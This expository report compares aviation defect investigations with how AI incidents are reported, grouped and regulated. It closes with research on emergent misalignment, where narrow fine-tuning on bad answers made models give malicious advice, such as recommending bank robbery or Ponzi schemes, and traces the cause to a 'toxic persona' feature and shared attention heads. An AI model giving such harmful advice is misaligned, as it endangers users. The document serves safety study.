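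### Several causes behind one accident

The Eastwind airplane's yaw damper was also out of adjustment, so it could move the rudder farther right than it should, and the damaged wiring could have caused a short circuit. The NTSB also found that many 737 crews lacked adequate training for a jammed or reversed rudder, and that the FAA had certified a rudder system without reliable backup. The FAA had certified the 737-300, the model that crashed near Pittsburgh, mostly under the requirements for the original 1967 models because the flight controls were similar.

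The FAA wrote its current order long after these accidents, but the order's rules would send the causes to different places:

| Finding | Kind of cause | Who would deal with it now |
|---|---|---|
| A valve that could jam and reverse the rudder | Product or part | The assigned engineer, with the review board |
| A misadjusted yaw damper and damaged wiring on Eastwind's airplane | Probably maintenance | The FAA service that oversees airline maintenance |
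| Inadequate training for a jammed rudder | Operations | The FAA service that oversees airline operations |
| Certification of a rudder without reliable backup | FAA process | The office responsible for certification |

In the NTSB's explanation, only the valve fault connects all three airplanes. Repairing the Eastwind airplane's wiring and readjusting its yaw damper would not make any other 737 safer. Better training might help crews survive a reversal, but the valve could still jam. The certification problem extends beyond the 737, and the NTSB wanted airliners in general to be able to land safely with a jammed control unless such a jam was extremely improbable.

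The investigators still had to decide how broadly to define the defect. The NTSB expected Boeing's redesigned valve to prevent the reversal that had most likely affected the three airplanes, but warned that other rudder failures could still make a 737 uncontrollable. The FAA formed an engineering board in May 1999 to analyze those failures, as the NTSB had recommended, according to FAA's *Findings and Recommendations* (2022). By September 2000, FAA-appointed experts had concluded that the earlier corrections left more than a dozen possible failures unaddressed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FAA Orders Boeing to Redesign, Retrofit 737 Rudder Control*. Boeing maintained that the most dangerous ones had already been eliminated, but the FAA ordered new rudder controls for nearly 4,000 aircraft, treating the lack of a reliable backup as a defect in itself.

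## Aircraft software faults that appear only under certain conditions

The 737's rudder reversed only when a valve was jammed and a pilot pushed hard on the pedal, so aviation already had experience with defects that need a trigger. Software gives a cleaner test of the skeptic's objection that failures cannot share a fault if they vary with inputs. It doesn't wear out, and a program with a mistake in it can run correctly for years until it receives a particular number or the airplane reaches a particular place. Authorities have ordered several fleet-wide corrections to such programs, and they would have had no basis for doing so if the objection were right.

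### One upset on an Airbus A320

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot corrected the descent after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The airplane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, the NTSB's preliminary findings show, as reposted in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

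AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* includes a service difficulty report filed by JetBlue. Flight data had led the airline to one of the airplane's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control its pitch and roll. Mechanics replaced the computer, the system passed its test, and they cleared the airplane for service. Anyone who read only that report would have seen a faulty computer on one airplane.

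Airbus tried to reproduce the upset on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. According to *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian space-weather center STCE, Airbus ruled out every explanation except a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle flips a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Airbus then told airlines that the ELAC B computer was vulnerable when it ran software version L104.

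*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that airliners do without radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger, slower and use more power. Their main protection is to have several channels do the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. Software can add another layer by keeping three copies of critical data, so that it can detect a corrupted copy and restore it. Daniels, an engineer who helped write such software for the A380's landing gear, suspects that the L104 update made a computer vulnerable to radiation by adding a function that lacked enough of both protections, though he calls this a guess. Airbus had not published the details by May 2026, and the NTSB was still investigating.

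On November 28, EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives requiring airlines to replace L104 with an earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. Airlines could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. In the United States, the directive covered 2,007 airplanes, but only about 550 might have needed the change, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Airlines did not have to change the others but could not convert them to the affected configuration.

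The directives cite a single occurrence. Three passengers have since sued, alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot glitch across its fleet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The allegation is unproven, but if it is correct, earlier occurrences may have happened that nobody connected to a defect in the ELAC.

Airbus may also have named the wrong trigger. Airbus (2025) publicly blamed "intense solar radiation", but STCE found no burst of high-energy solar particles in progress that day and considers a cosmic ray more plausible. Such an error would matter little to the fix, because the airlines removed the vulnerable software. If Airbus had instead told them not to fly during solar storms, the JetBlue flight would still have departed.

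### Seven runways that blanked the Boeing 737's displays

In 2019 the FAA received reports of three incidents in which Boeing 737 NGs, the generation before the 737 MAX, lost all six main display screens while flying into Barrow, Alaska (FAA, 2019). The screens stayed blank until the crew selected a different runway.

Investigators found that the screens went blank when an airplane had a certain combination of software and the crew selected an instrument approach to a runway with a true heading of 270 degrees (due west) and particular latitude and longitude values. Only seven runways in the world had the values that caused the problem, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024). They were in the United States, Colombia and Guyana. Someone who grouped the three incidents by location would have seen a problem specific to Barrow and had no reason to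 warn crews in South America.

The FAA first dealt with the trigger by giving airlines 14 days, in December 2019, to add a flight manual page that prohibited selecting the seven runways. By 2024 Boeing had new software, and the FAA required it on the affected airplanes in a directive covering 1,739 US aircraft. Pegasus Airlines asked the agency to note that the requirements applied only to operation at those runways. The FAA refused, because airlines had to install the software regardless of where they flew. It did exempt airplanes with an older version of the display software after Boeing and Southwest Airlines pointed out that this version lacked the error. The directive therefore applied to airplanes with the fault, even those that never went near a runway that could expose it.

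Location also triggered a defect in a Collins satellite navigation receiver. In 2019, airlines lost GPS data or accuracy inside a funnel-shaped region around the 180th meridian. The FAA then found that the receiver, when running certain software, could give a wrong position there.

### Boeing 787 units that fail after too long without a restart

*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2015) describes a 787 software fault that Boeing found in laboratory testing, with no reported failures in service. A software counter in the airplane's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting each unit into a failsafe mode. If a crew had powered up all four main units together, all four would shut down at the same time, even in flight, and the airplane would lose its alternating current. Having several units usually protects against the failure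 of one, but identical software started at the same time fails in all of them at once.

The FAA does not explain the number 248, but it fits the limit of a common type of counter. A signed 32-bit integer can count up to 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.147 billion. If it increases by one every hundredth of a second, it reaches that limit after about 21.47 million seconds, or 248.6 days.

The 2015 directive covered 28 US airplanes and required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days. An airline that missed one shutdown would still reach the next, at 240 days, before the fault could occur. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new generator software for 55 US airplanes and let airlines stop the shutdowns once they had installed it.

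Similar problems had appeared elsewhere on the 787. All three flight control modules might reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016). A later FAA directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), covered 196 US airplanes whose central computer system might stop checking for out-of-date data after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch also failed, pilots could see wrong altitudes or airspeeds that looked valid.

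An airline that switched off its 787s every three weeks would in principle prevent all of these failures, although they involve three different systems and appear at different times. Stopping a group of failures with one action therefore does not prove that they share a defect, because the action may only remove a trigger that several defects have in common. An AI developer could make this mistake by shortening the maximum conversation length and concluding that all the failures that disappeared had a single cause.

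### How authorities write down a fault and its trigger

A complete description of such a defect includes the fault, which is always present, and the condition that exposes it, but authorities do not always give both.

| Description | Standing fault | Condition that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA directive on 787 generators, 2015 | A software counter that overflows | 248 days of continuous power |
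| FAA directive on 737 displays, 2024 | Errors in certain display software | Selecting an approach to one of seven runways |
| Airbus message to A320 operators, 2025 | A vulnerability in ELAC B hardware with L104 software | Exposure to solar flares |
| EASA directive on the A320, 2026 | A malfunction of ELAC B L104 | Not given |
| FAA directive on the 787's central computer system, 2020 | Not given, only its effect | 51 days of continuous power |

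EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the agency's emergency order, specified the affected computer more clearly, by two part numbers. It still did not mention radiation, and it called the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Airlines can comply without knowing the trigger because the part numbers identify the computers that need replacing. For the 787's central computer system, the FAA knew when the function might fail and could order regular restarts, but it called this an interim action. Airlines could not safely stop the restarts until someone found and corrected the fault.

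Separating the fault from the trigger also helps distinguish failures that look alike. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators blamed flight control software that could mishandle repeated spikes in data from a faulty sensor unit, and considered a bit flip extremely unlikely. STCE sees a "common underlying vulnerability" in that accident and the JetBlue upset, because in both cases bad data led a computer to move the airplane. This is true but too broad to guide a correction, since reinstalling L103+ on every A320 would not fix the A330's software fault.

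### What these cases establish for AI

The aircraft cases partly answer the skeptic's objection. A failure can depend on a runway's coordinates, how long the power has been on, or an unpredictable particle strike, and still come from a fault that exists in every copy. Dependence on inputs therefore doesn't by itself prevent grouping. The authorities also acted after few occurrences, and apparently before any in the case of the 787 generators.

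But the engineers could trace the 787 generator fault to a counter. An AI developer may not be able to locate a defect this way, because a language model has no such separate part. The A320 case is more similar to a model's. It is publicly known only that the fault lies somewhere in the combination of ELAC B and L104, and the authorities corrected it by going back to a version without the problem. A developer can also restore an earlier model version without understanding what went wrong in the new one, but this requires evidence that the earlier version lacks the defect, and it undoes the update's improvements.

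Aircraft and AI defects differ more in their triggers. Once investigators understood the display error, they could check the world's runways and find all seven that would set it off. No comparable list exists for prompts. A developer may know that a model gives bad medical advice when users sound upset, but "sound upset" has no exact boundary, and a paraphrase that no tester tried may cause the same failure. The A320's trigger was also hard to identify, but Airbus could describe the physical event, a flipped bit, and test what the software did afterward.

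The effects of a correction are also easier to limit in conventional software. Southwest warned the FAA that Boeing's new display software was incompatible with a head-up display on 15 percent of its fleet and would require switching that display off. The airline could identify the affected equipment and count the airplanes before installing the software. When a developer retrains a model to stop one kind of answer, the retraining changes weights that also produce answers to unrelated questions, and some of those answers may change in ways nobody thought to test.

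### Proposed rules for machine-learned aircraft components

Aviation also faces this problem as manufacturers develop components that learn from data, such as a camera system that recognizes runways. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, which built on its 2024 guidance for machine-learning applications. It accepted comments until February 2026. The draft was not binding, and EASA planned another proposal to apply the general provisions to particular areas of aviation.

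Under that guidance, an applicant defines an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the component is supposed to work, and gives the system a way to detect inputs outside it. For failures in service, the applicant decides in advance which data to record, then uses it to check whether the assumptions behind the original safety assessment still hold. Investigators would therefore have the inputs that preceded a failure, which AI incident reports based on press articles often lack.

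The standards bodies SAE International (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) have worked on a joint standard for developing and certifying machine-learning components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still in draft in 2025. The draft concentrated on models that engineers train before installation and then freeze. If one aircraft's frozen model has a defect, investigators can still infer that other aircraft with the same version have it too. A corrected model becomes a new version that needs its own evidence.

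The design domain partly compensates for the missing list of triggers. If a runway detector fails in fog and wasn't designed for fog, engineers can prohibit its use in those conditions, as the FAA prohibited use of the seven runways. But if it fails on a clear day inside its domain, engineers have to work out from the recorded image and the wrong answer which other images would cause the same failure.

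## How AI incidents are reported and grouped now

People who keep public records of AI incidents usually work from news stories and have to decide when to group two stories together. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out that database's rules as of October 1. The database's editors record public allegations of harm or near harm without investigating whether each one is true.

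### Reports, incidents and variants

An editor enters each article, court filing or other document as a report and then decides which incident it describes. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editor attaches the regulator's notice to the existing incident because it concerns the same obstruction. The editor usually adds lawsuits and apologies there too.

If the robotaxi blocked another ambulance a month later, that would be a separate event. The editor could record it as a variant of the first if it met three conditions:

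- It involves the same intelligent system.
- The causative factors are substantially similar.
- The harms are substantially similar.

A group of variants is the database's closest equivalent to a group of occurrences that share a defect, but the two groups may not contain the same incidents. Suppose a chatbot loses track of instructions in long conversations, and one user gets a wrong dose while another loses a folder of files. The two incidents have the same cause, but the harms are so different that an editor would not treat them as variants. The FAA avoids this problem because its decisions are about causes.

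The condition about the system is also loose, because the database's definition of an AI system can include interfaces, tools, human operators and workflows as well as a model. Editors typically tag the system by a product name such as ChatGPT. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a system named in 2022 may differ technically from one with the same name in 2026. Two incidents could therefore meet the condition even if the models involved had different weights. Incidents involving two companies' products could also fail it when both products run on the same weights.

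If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the incidents, editors should usually link the two as "related" rather than call one a variant of the other. For example, two law firms might file briefs citing cases that don't exist, without disclosing which tools they used. The errors look alike, but they may come from different developers' models, and editors are not allowed to guess the developer from the writing style or a product's popularity. If both firms did use the same model, the database will not show it unless somebody names the tool later.

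Even when all three conditions hold, editors can keep two events separate if combining them would obscure different actors, places, official responses or historical significance. This makes sense in an archive, where readers may want to find a particular death or lawsuit. But an engineer counting the occurrences of one defect would have to regroup the incidents, and the "related" links would only partly help. Editors also use those links for incidents that share a company, a campaign or a history of litigation, and according to the guide, a link does not prove a common cause.

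### Campaigns and issues

A coordinated campaign, such as a series of deepfakes that one group directs at an election, can be a single incident if the actors, tools, targets and objective are the same. One deepfake within it may also get its own record if, for example, it has a separate victim or consequence that people would want to look up, but editors should not create a record for every post. A campaign record is poor evidence of a defect because it groups occurrences by the people behind them, and the model may have worked exactly as its developer intended.

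An *issue* is a hazard, vulnerability or recurring concern that nobody has yet tied to a qualifying event. For example, a paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack would be an issue. Issues somewhat resemble the defects that aircraft manufacturers must report before any accident. However, an issue does not work like the FAA's "safety issue", because the guide describes no step for grouping existing incidents under an issue that turns out to explain them.

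By default, the database also excludes many failures that caused no harm, such as failed benchmarks and invented facts that stayed in a private draft. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count as a near harm either, because its safeguard worked. These limits keep the database focused on harm, but they exclude events that could reveal a defect early. For example, the first evidence that a 737's rudder could reverse came from a ground check in which nobody was hurt.

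### Where variants came from

The 2022 paper *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced both variants and issues. It drew its distinction between a risk and an event from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of known software weaknesses. It took the use of tiers from aviation, where accidents are more serious than incidents and have stricter reporting requirements. It did not adopt the FAA's practice of tracing many reports to one fault.

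Variants were mainly meant to save editors work. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but no known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian. If someone later reported every misidentification, editors would not have time to write a full record for each. They could write one and list the rest as variants, since the system, technical failings and harms would be the same. The paper predicted that text and image generators would produce thousands of similar incidents. It proposed giving each variant a number based on its parent incident's number so that people could still cite it.

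McGregor, Paeth and Lam also hoped to build large datasets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use for safety tests. They described this in the blog post that accompanied the paper, also called *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, and planned to start with harmful generated text. Such datasets would help anyone trying to work out whether a group of incidents had one cause.

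It is unclear how many variants the database has now, but they seem to play a small part. In the guide's basic workflow, an editor chooses between an existing incident and a new one, and has to consult the detailed rules if a variant's status is unclear. The definition has also loosened since 2022, when a variant had to share "the same causative factors" with a known incident. Now substantial similarity is enough, which is more realistic for editors who work from press articles but makes a group of variants weaker evidence of a single defect.

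The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. Its software collects news articles about AI incidents and hazards and groups those about the same event into one entry. Six crashes from the same defect therefore become six entries, and somebody else has to determine whether they share a cause.

### What EU law requires developers to report

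Laws that make developers report incidents could in principle give authorities much better information than the press does. Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union must report every "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. For a language model, this could mean keeping the exact weights and configuration that failed.

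Article 73 of the EU AI Act has no provision for combining incidents with the same cause. If one defect led to fifty serious incidents, the provider would apparently have to file fifty reports, each with the authorities of the country where the incident happened. National authorities must pass every incident on to the European Commission, which could connect them, but Article 73 does not require it to.

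In July 2026 the European Union amended the law in a way that may make grouping easier. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, it now has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, instead of to national authorities. There are exceptions, including for many regulated products. Staff who receive all of a company's reports are much more likely to notice when several describe the same fault.

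The same amendment kept Article 73's starting date of August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty will probably cover few systems. Most systems already on the market by those dates will also be exempt unless their designs change significantly. However, providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

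The European Commission gave providers an early draft of its guidance and template for reporting serious AI incidents. The guidance was meant to clarify definitions and explain how the reporting duty relates to other reporting laws (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the template as having five sections, including one for data about the system. The Commission sought to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible, and it left general-purpose models out of the draft (European Commission, 2025).

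General-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have their own rule. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a separate template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The FAA's experience with airlines that feared disclosure suggests that this reassurance matters.

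The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to the aviation approach. It is voluntary, but a provider can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. Signatories agree to name the model involved, describe the chain of events, and analyze the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. They also report relevant patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses. If several similar serious incidents occur, they may add the later ones to their report on the first. Because the incidents only have to be similar, a company could in theory group them by symptom rather than by cause, but the AI Office could use the root cause analysis to check the grouping.

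### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which take the most computing power to train. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents," as described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, requires reports to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

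The statute does not require a field for the model version, so two reports about the same weights might have nothing in common but the developer's name. The four items are only a minimum, so the office could presumably add fields to its form, and a developer can give more detail in the statement or in an amended report.

New York's RAISE Act lists the same four items but sets a shorter deadline, according to the bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules, so it too might ask for more information.

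| Rule | First report due | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | No provision |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Similar incidents can join the report on the first |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No provision |
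| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No provision |

Few incidents will be reported to either state. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits reportable incidents to four categories, and New York uses the same wording. The categories are the theft or modification of a model's weights, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model's deception of its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

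A chatbot that recommended dangerous doses to two hundred people in two hundred conversations would probably not qualify under either law, because each conversation harms one person and neither law has a rule for adding up incidents with the same cause. The texts don't settle whether the whole series could count as one incident.

California and New York also exempt the reports from public records laws. Their offices will publish yearly summaries of anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, so outside researchers won't be able to group the incidents. The state offices could try, but the laws don't direct them to.

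### EU rules that group by cause

Other fields have legal rules for grouping incidents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to report major IT failures. Under a 2024 regulation that supplements it, several smaller incidents count as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and are together serious enough to qualify as major. Most of these companies must check for such repeats every month.

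If a bank's payment system fails briefly in March, April and June, and the same faulty update seems to have caused all three failures, the bank has to consider them together, even if none is big enough to report on its own. The shared cause only has to be apparent, so the bank doesn't need proof of it before it reports. The US rule of 1949 on chronic mechanical conditions had a similar aim.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices uses grouping to reduce the number of reports. A manufacturer may send periodic summaries of similar serious incidents with the same device or type of device if it has identified the root cause, if it has already taken corrective action in the field, or if the incidents are common and well documented. It must first agree on the format, content and frequency of the summaries with the authority that coordinates the case. Manufacturers must also report a significant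 rise in certain less serious incidents, so authorities can learn of a problem from its frequency alone.

Both rules could be useful for AI. A developer could be required to report when many small harms seem to come from one defect, as under DORA, and could then switch to summaries once it and the regulator understood the defect. One weakness is that both rules rely on the company to identify the cause. A bank that doesn't want to file a report has a reason to attribute three outages to three separate causes, and a device maker has a reason to put an unfamiliar failure in a group that the authorities already consider explained.

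Some AI incidents will fall under these rules anyway. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits the extra reporting to breaches of fundamental rights, so injuries are still reported under the device rules, including through their summaries. A similar exception covers providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and would apply to a bank if DORA's duties count as equivalent. Incidents caused by a faulty diagnostic model could then be grouped by cause, while the provider of a faulty hiring model would have to report each incident separately.

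### What a report needs before anyone can group it

An investigator can do little to group an AI incident report with others unless it contains six kinds of information. The table compares these with what the AI Incident Database records and what the two state laws require.

| Information | Use in grouping | AI Incident Database | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Shows whether the incidents involved the same weights | Product or model name, if known | Not required |
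| Deployment configuration | Helps separate a fault in the weights from one in a prompt, tool or filter | Only what a source describes | Not required |
| Full input and output | Lets a tester rerun the failure and vary the input | Only what a source quotes | Not required |
| Tool calls | Show what the model read and did outside the conversation | Only what a source describes | Not required |
| Time | Connects the failure to an update | A date, sometimes only of a lawsuit or article | Date |
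| Amount of use | Turns a number of incidents into a rate | Not recorded | Not required |

The date is the only one of the six that both kinds of record reliably include, and it may not be the date of the harm. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the day of the harmful event if they can. If they can't, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then of the first public report, and finally of the article. These dates can be months or years apart. If the developer changed the weights in between, an investigator who relied on the recorded date would test the wrong version, fail to reproduce the problem, and perhaps conclude it never existed.

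Inputs are nearly as important. The database keeps the full text of each source, so it includes a prompt if a journalist quoted it. But an article or a screenshot usually shows only the striking part of a conversation. The user might have spent an hour on another subject first, or uploaded a document that the model misread. The operator's system prompt would not appear in the screenshot. The investigator would have the model's answer without most of the text that produced it.

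Tool calls matter most for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks through other software. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the cause might be the model's choice of command, a permission that was too broad, or a tool that returned the wrong file name. The log of calls would usually narrow down the cause, whereas a news report that "an AI agent deleted the data" is consistent with all three.

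An investigator doesn't need usage data to show that two incidents belong together, but the database's guide warns against treating incident counts as safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

### What only the developer can see

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can usually supply most of the missing information. It knows which weights produced a response and when it changed them, and it can count the conversations. If it keeps logs, it can also search them for failures that nobody reported. Outsiders can do this only if the developer shares data or an authority demands it.

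The developer also lacks some information. It may see that its model gave a wrong dose but not learn whether anybody took it. If another company built the product, that company may hold the records of what its own filters and tools did. If the developer has published the model's weights, it may have no logs of their use. Investigating a single occurrence can therefore require records from the developer, the operator and the person who was harmed.

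The European Union's July amendment addressed part of this. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to tell it about known limitations and "failure modes" and give it targeted technical access. This duty falls under the postponed rules, and a provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty covers only information going from the original provider to the new one. To group incidents from several products that run on the same model, the model's developer would also need the companies that make those products to report their failures to it.

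Privacy limits how much anyone can share about an AI incident. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and these details may identify them even without their names. EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the AI Act. The July amendment lets providers use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. They may not pass this data to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not earlier. If the bias later returned, an investigator might have no original cases to compare with the new ones.

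Regulators can overcome some of these limits. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to give it access, explain how a system works, and retain data that the office considers necessary. It could use this last power to have the company keep the logs of a suspected group of incidents past their normal deletion date, but it would need to act quickly if the company deletes conversations after a few weeks.

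Developers could also share information about failures without sharing conversations. A record with the model version, the date, the type of tool involved and a count of similar failures would let an operator or another developer check for the same problem. The developer could replace the original input with an artificial example that contains nothing from the user. Before sharing it, the developer would have to run the example many times on the same version to confirm that it produces the same failure.

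## What experiments and post-mortems show about the causes of model failures

An investigator with good records may be able to reproduce two failures and still not know whether they have the same cause. To find out, someone has to change something and see whether both failures stop. Researchers have done this in planned experiments on several kinds of model failure, and developers have done it under time pressure while customers were reporting problems.

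How much an experiment or post-mortem proves about the cause of a failure depends on what the investigators changed. If complaints begin on the day of an update, the update may be the cause, but the timing is only a correlation. Researchers get stronger evidence when they alter part of the model's computation while it runs and check whether the failure becomes rarer. Retraining can test what in the training caused a failure, provided there is a control model whose training differed in only one respect.

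### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means giving the finished model a short extra round of training. They trained it on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterward it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

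Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 questions on other topics. A model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

The researchers also trained models on correct answers in the same fields, and those models did not become misaligned. The wrong answers, rather than the extra training itself, must have caused the misalignment. Retraining with a proper control, as in this experiment, provides about the strongest causal evidence available for a language model.

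Someone collecting complaints about the car-advice model without knowing its history might find one about a bank robbery and another about a dangerous hangover cure. The AI Incident Database's rule on similar harms would separate them. But both would come from the same few thousand training examples, and leaving those out would have prevented both. The examples therefore meet the definition of a root cause, which answers the skeptic's claim that failures on such different inputs cannot share one.

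But these researchers created the defect themselves by training models on a lot of bad data. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code was bad. Training on ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So the experiments show that one cause can produce very different failures, but not how often this happens in products.

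### The cause inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for what the bad training had changed. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler components called *features*. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as sarcasm.

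Researchers compared 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after the training that made it misaligned, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then "steered" the model by adding each feature to its activations, or subtracting it, as the model wrote. Adding the ten features with the strongest effect made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest of the ten normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined.

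This intervention on model internals worked in both directions, but the ten features didn't all have the same effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm and satire feature did produce factual errors. An engineer could count the bad training data as one defect, or count each feature as a separate defect. Counting the data makes more sense if the aim is to prevent the whole group of failures.

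Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including nasty ones, and that training on bad examples then amplifies the nasty ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with further interventions that used matched random controls. The researchers extracted the persona component before any misaligned model existed, so they could not simply have been describing the damage afterward. If this explanation is right, every model built on the same base may have the same weakness, even if only some were trained on data that exposes it.

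Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, smaller parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each pushed the model toward misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

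They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of answers that an automated judge called misaligned.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
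| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sports but much weaker for medicine, where random replacements also helped a little. The experiment used only nine test questions, with sixteen answers to each. It also replaced five heads in each copy, only three of which were common to all copies, so it doesn't isolate the shared heads. A separate test isolated them by transplanting only those three between copies. On average, the transplanted heads recovered 59 to 119 percent of the original heads' effect, but Haseeb and Tahir measured this by how strongly the model favored one prepared answer over another, not by what it wrote.

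### How far the shared cause extends

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a fault that was narrower than the model's weights as a whole and broader than a single wording, though it fades gradually. Before any bad training, they ran the original model on the bad training data, averaged its activations, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After the training, the nearest prompts tended to draw the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In the original models it was only −0.07.

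This is a correlation, and it is probably inflated because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result. Individual prompts would be harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment was broad but uneven, and that activations from before the bad training could predict which questions it would affect.

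Other results from Li and colleagues count against a single mechanism. Training on advice caused significantly more misalignment than training on code with the same content. They also compared the internal directions that separate a model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. In the open model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial training were similar (0.77, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its misalignment significantly worse.

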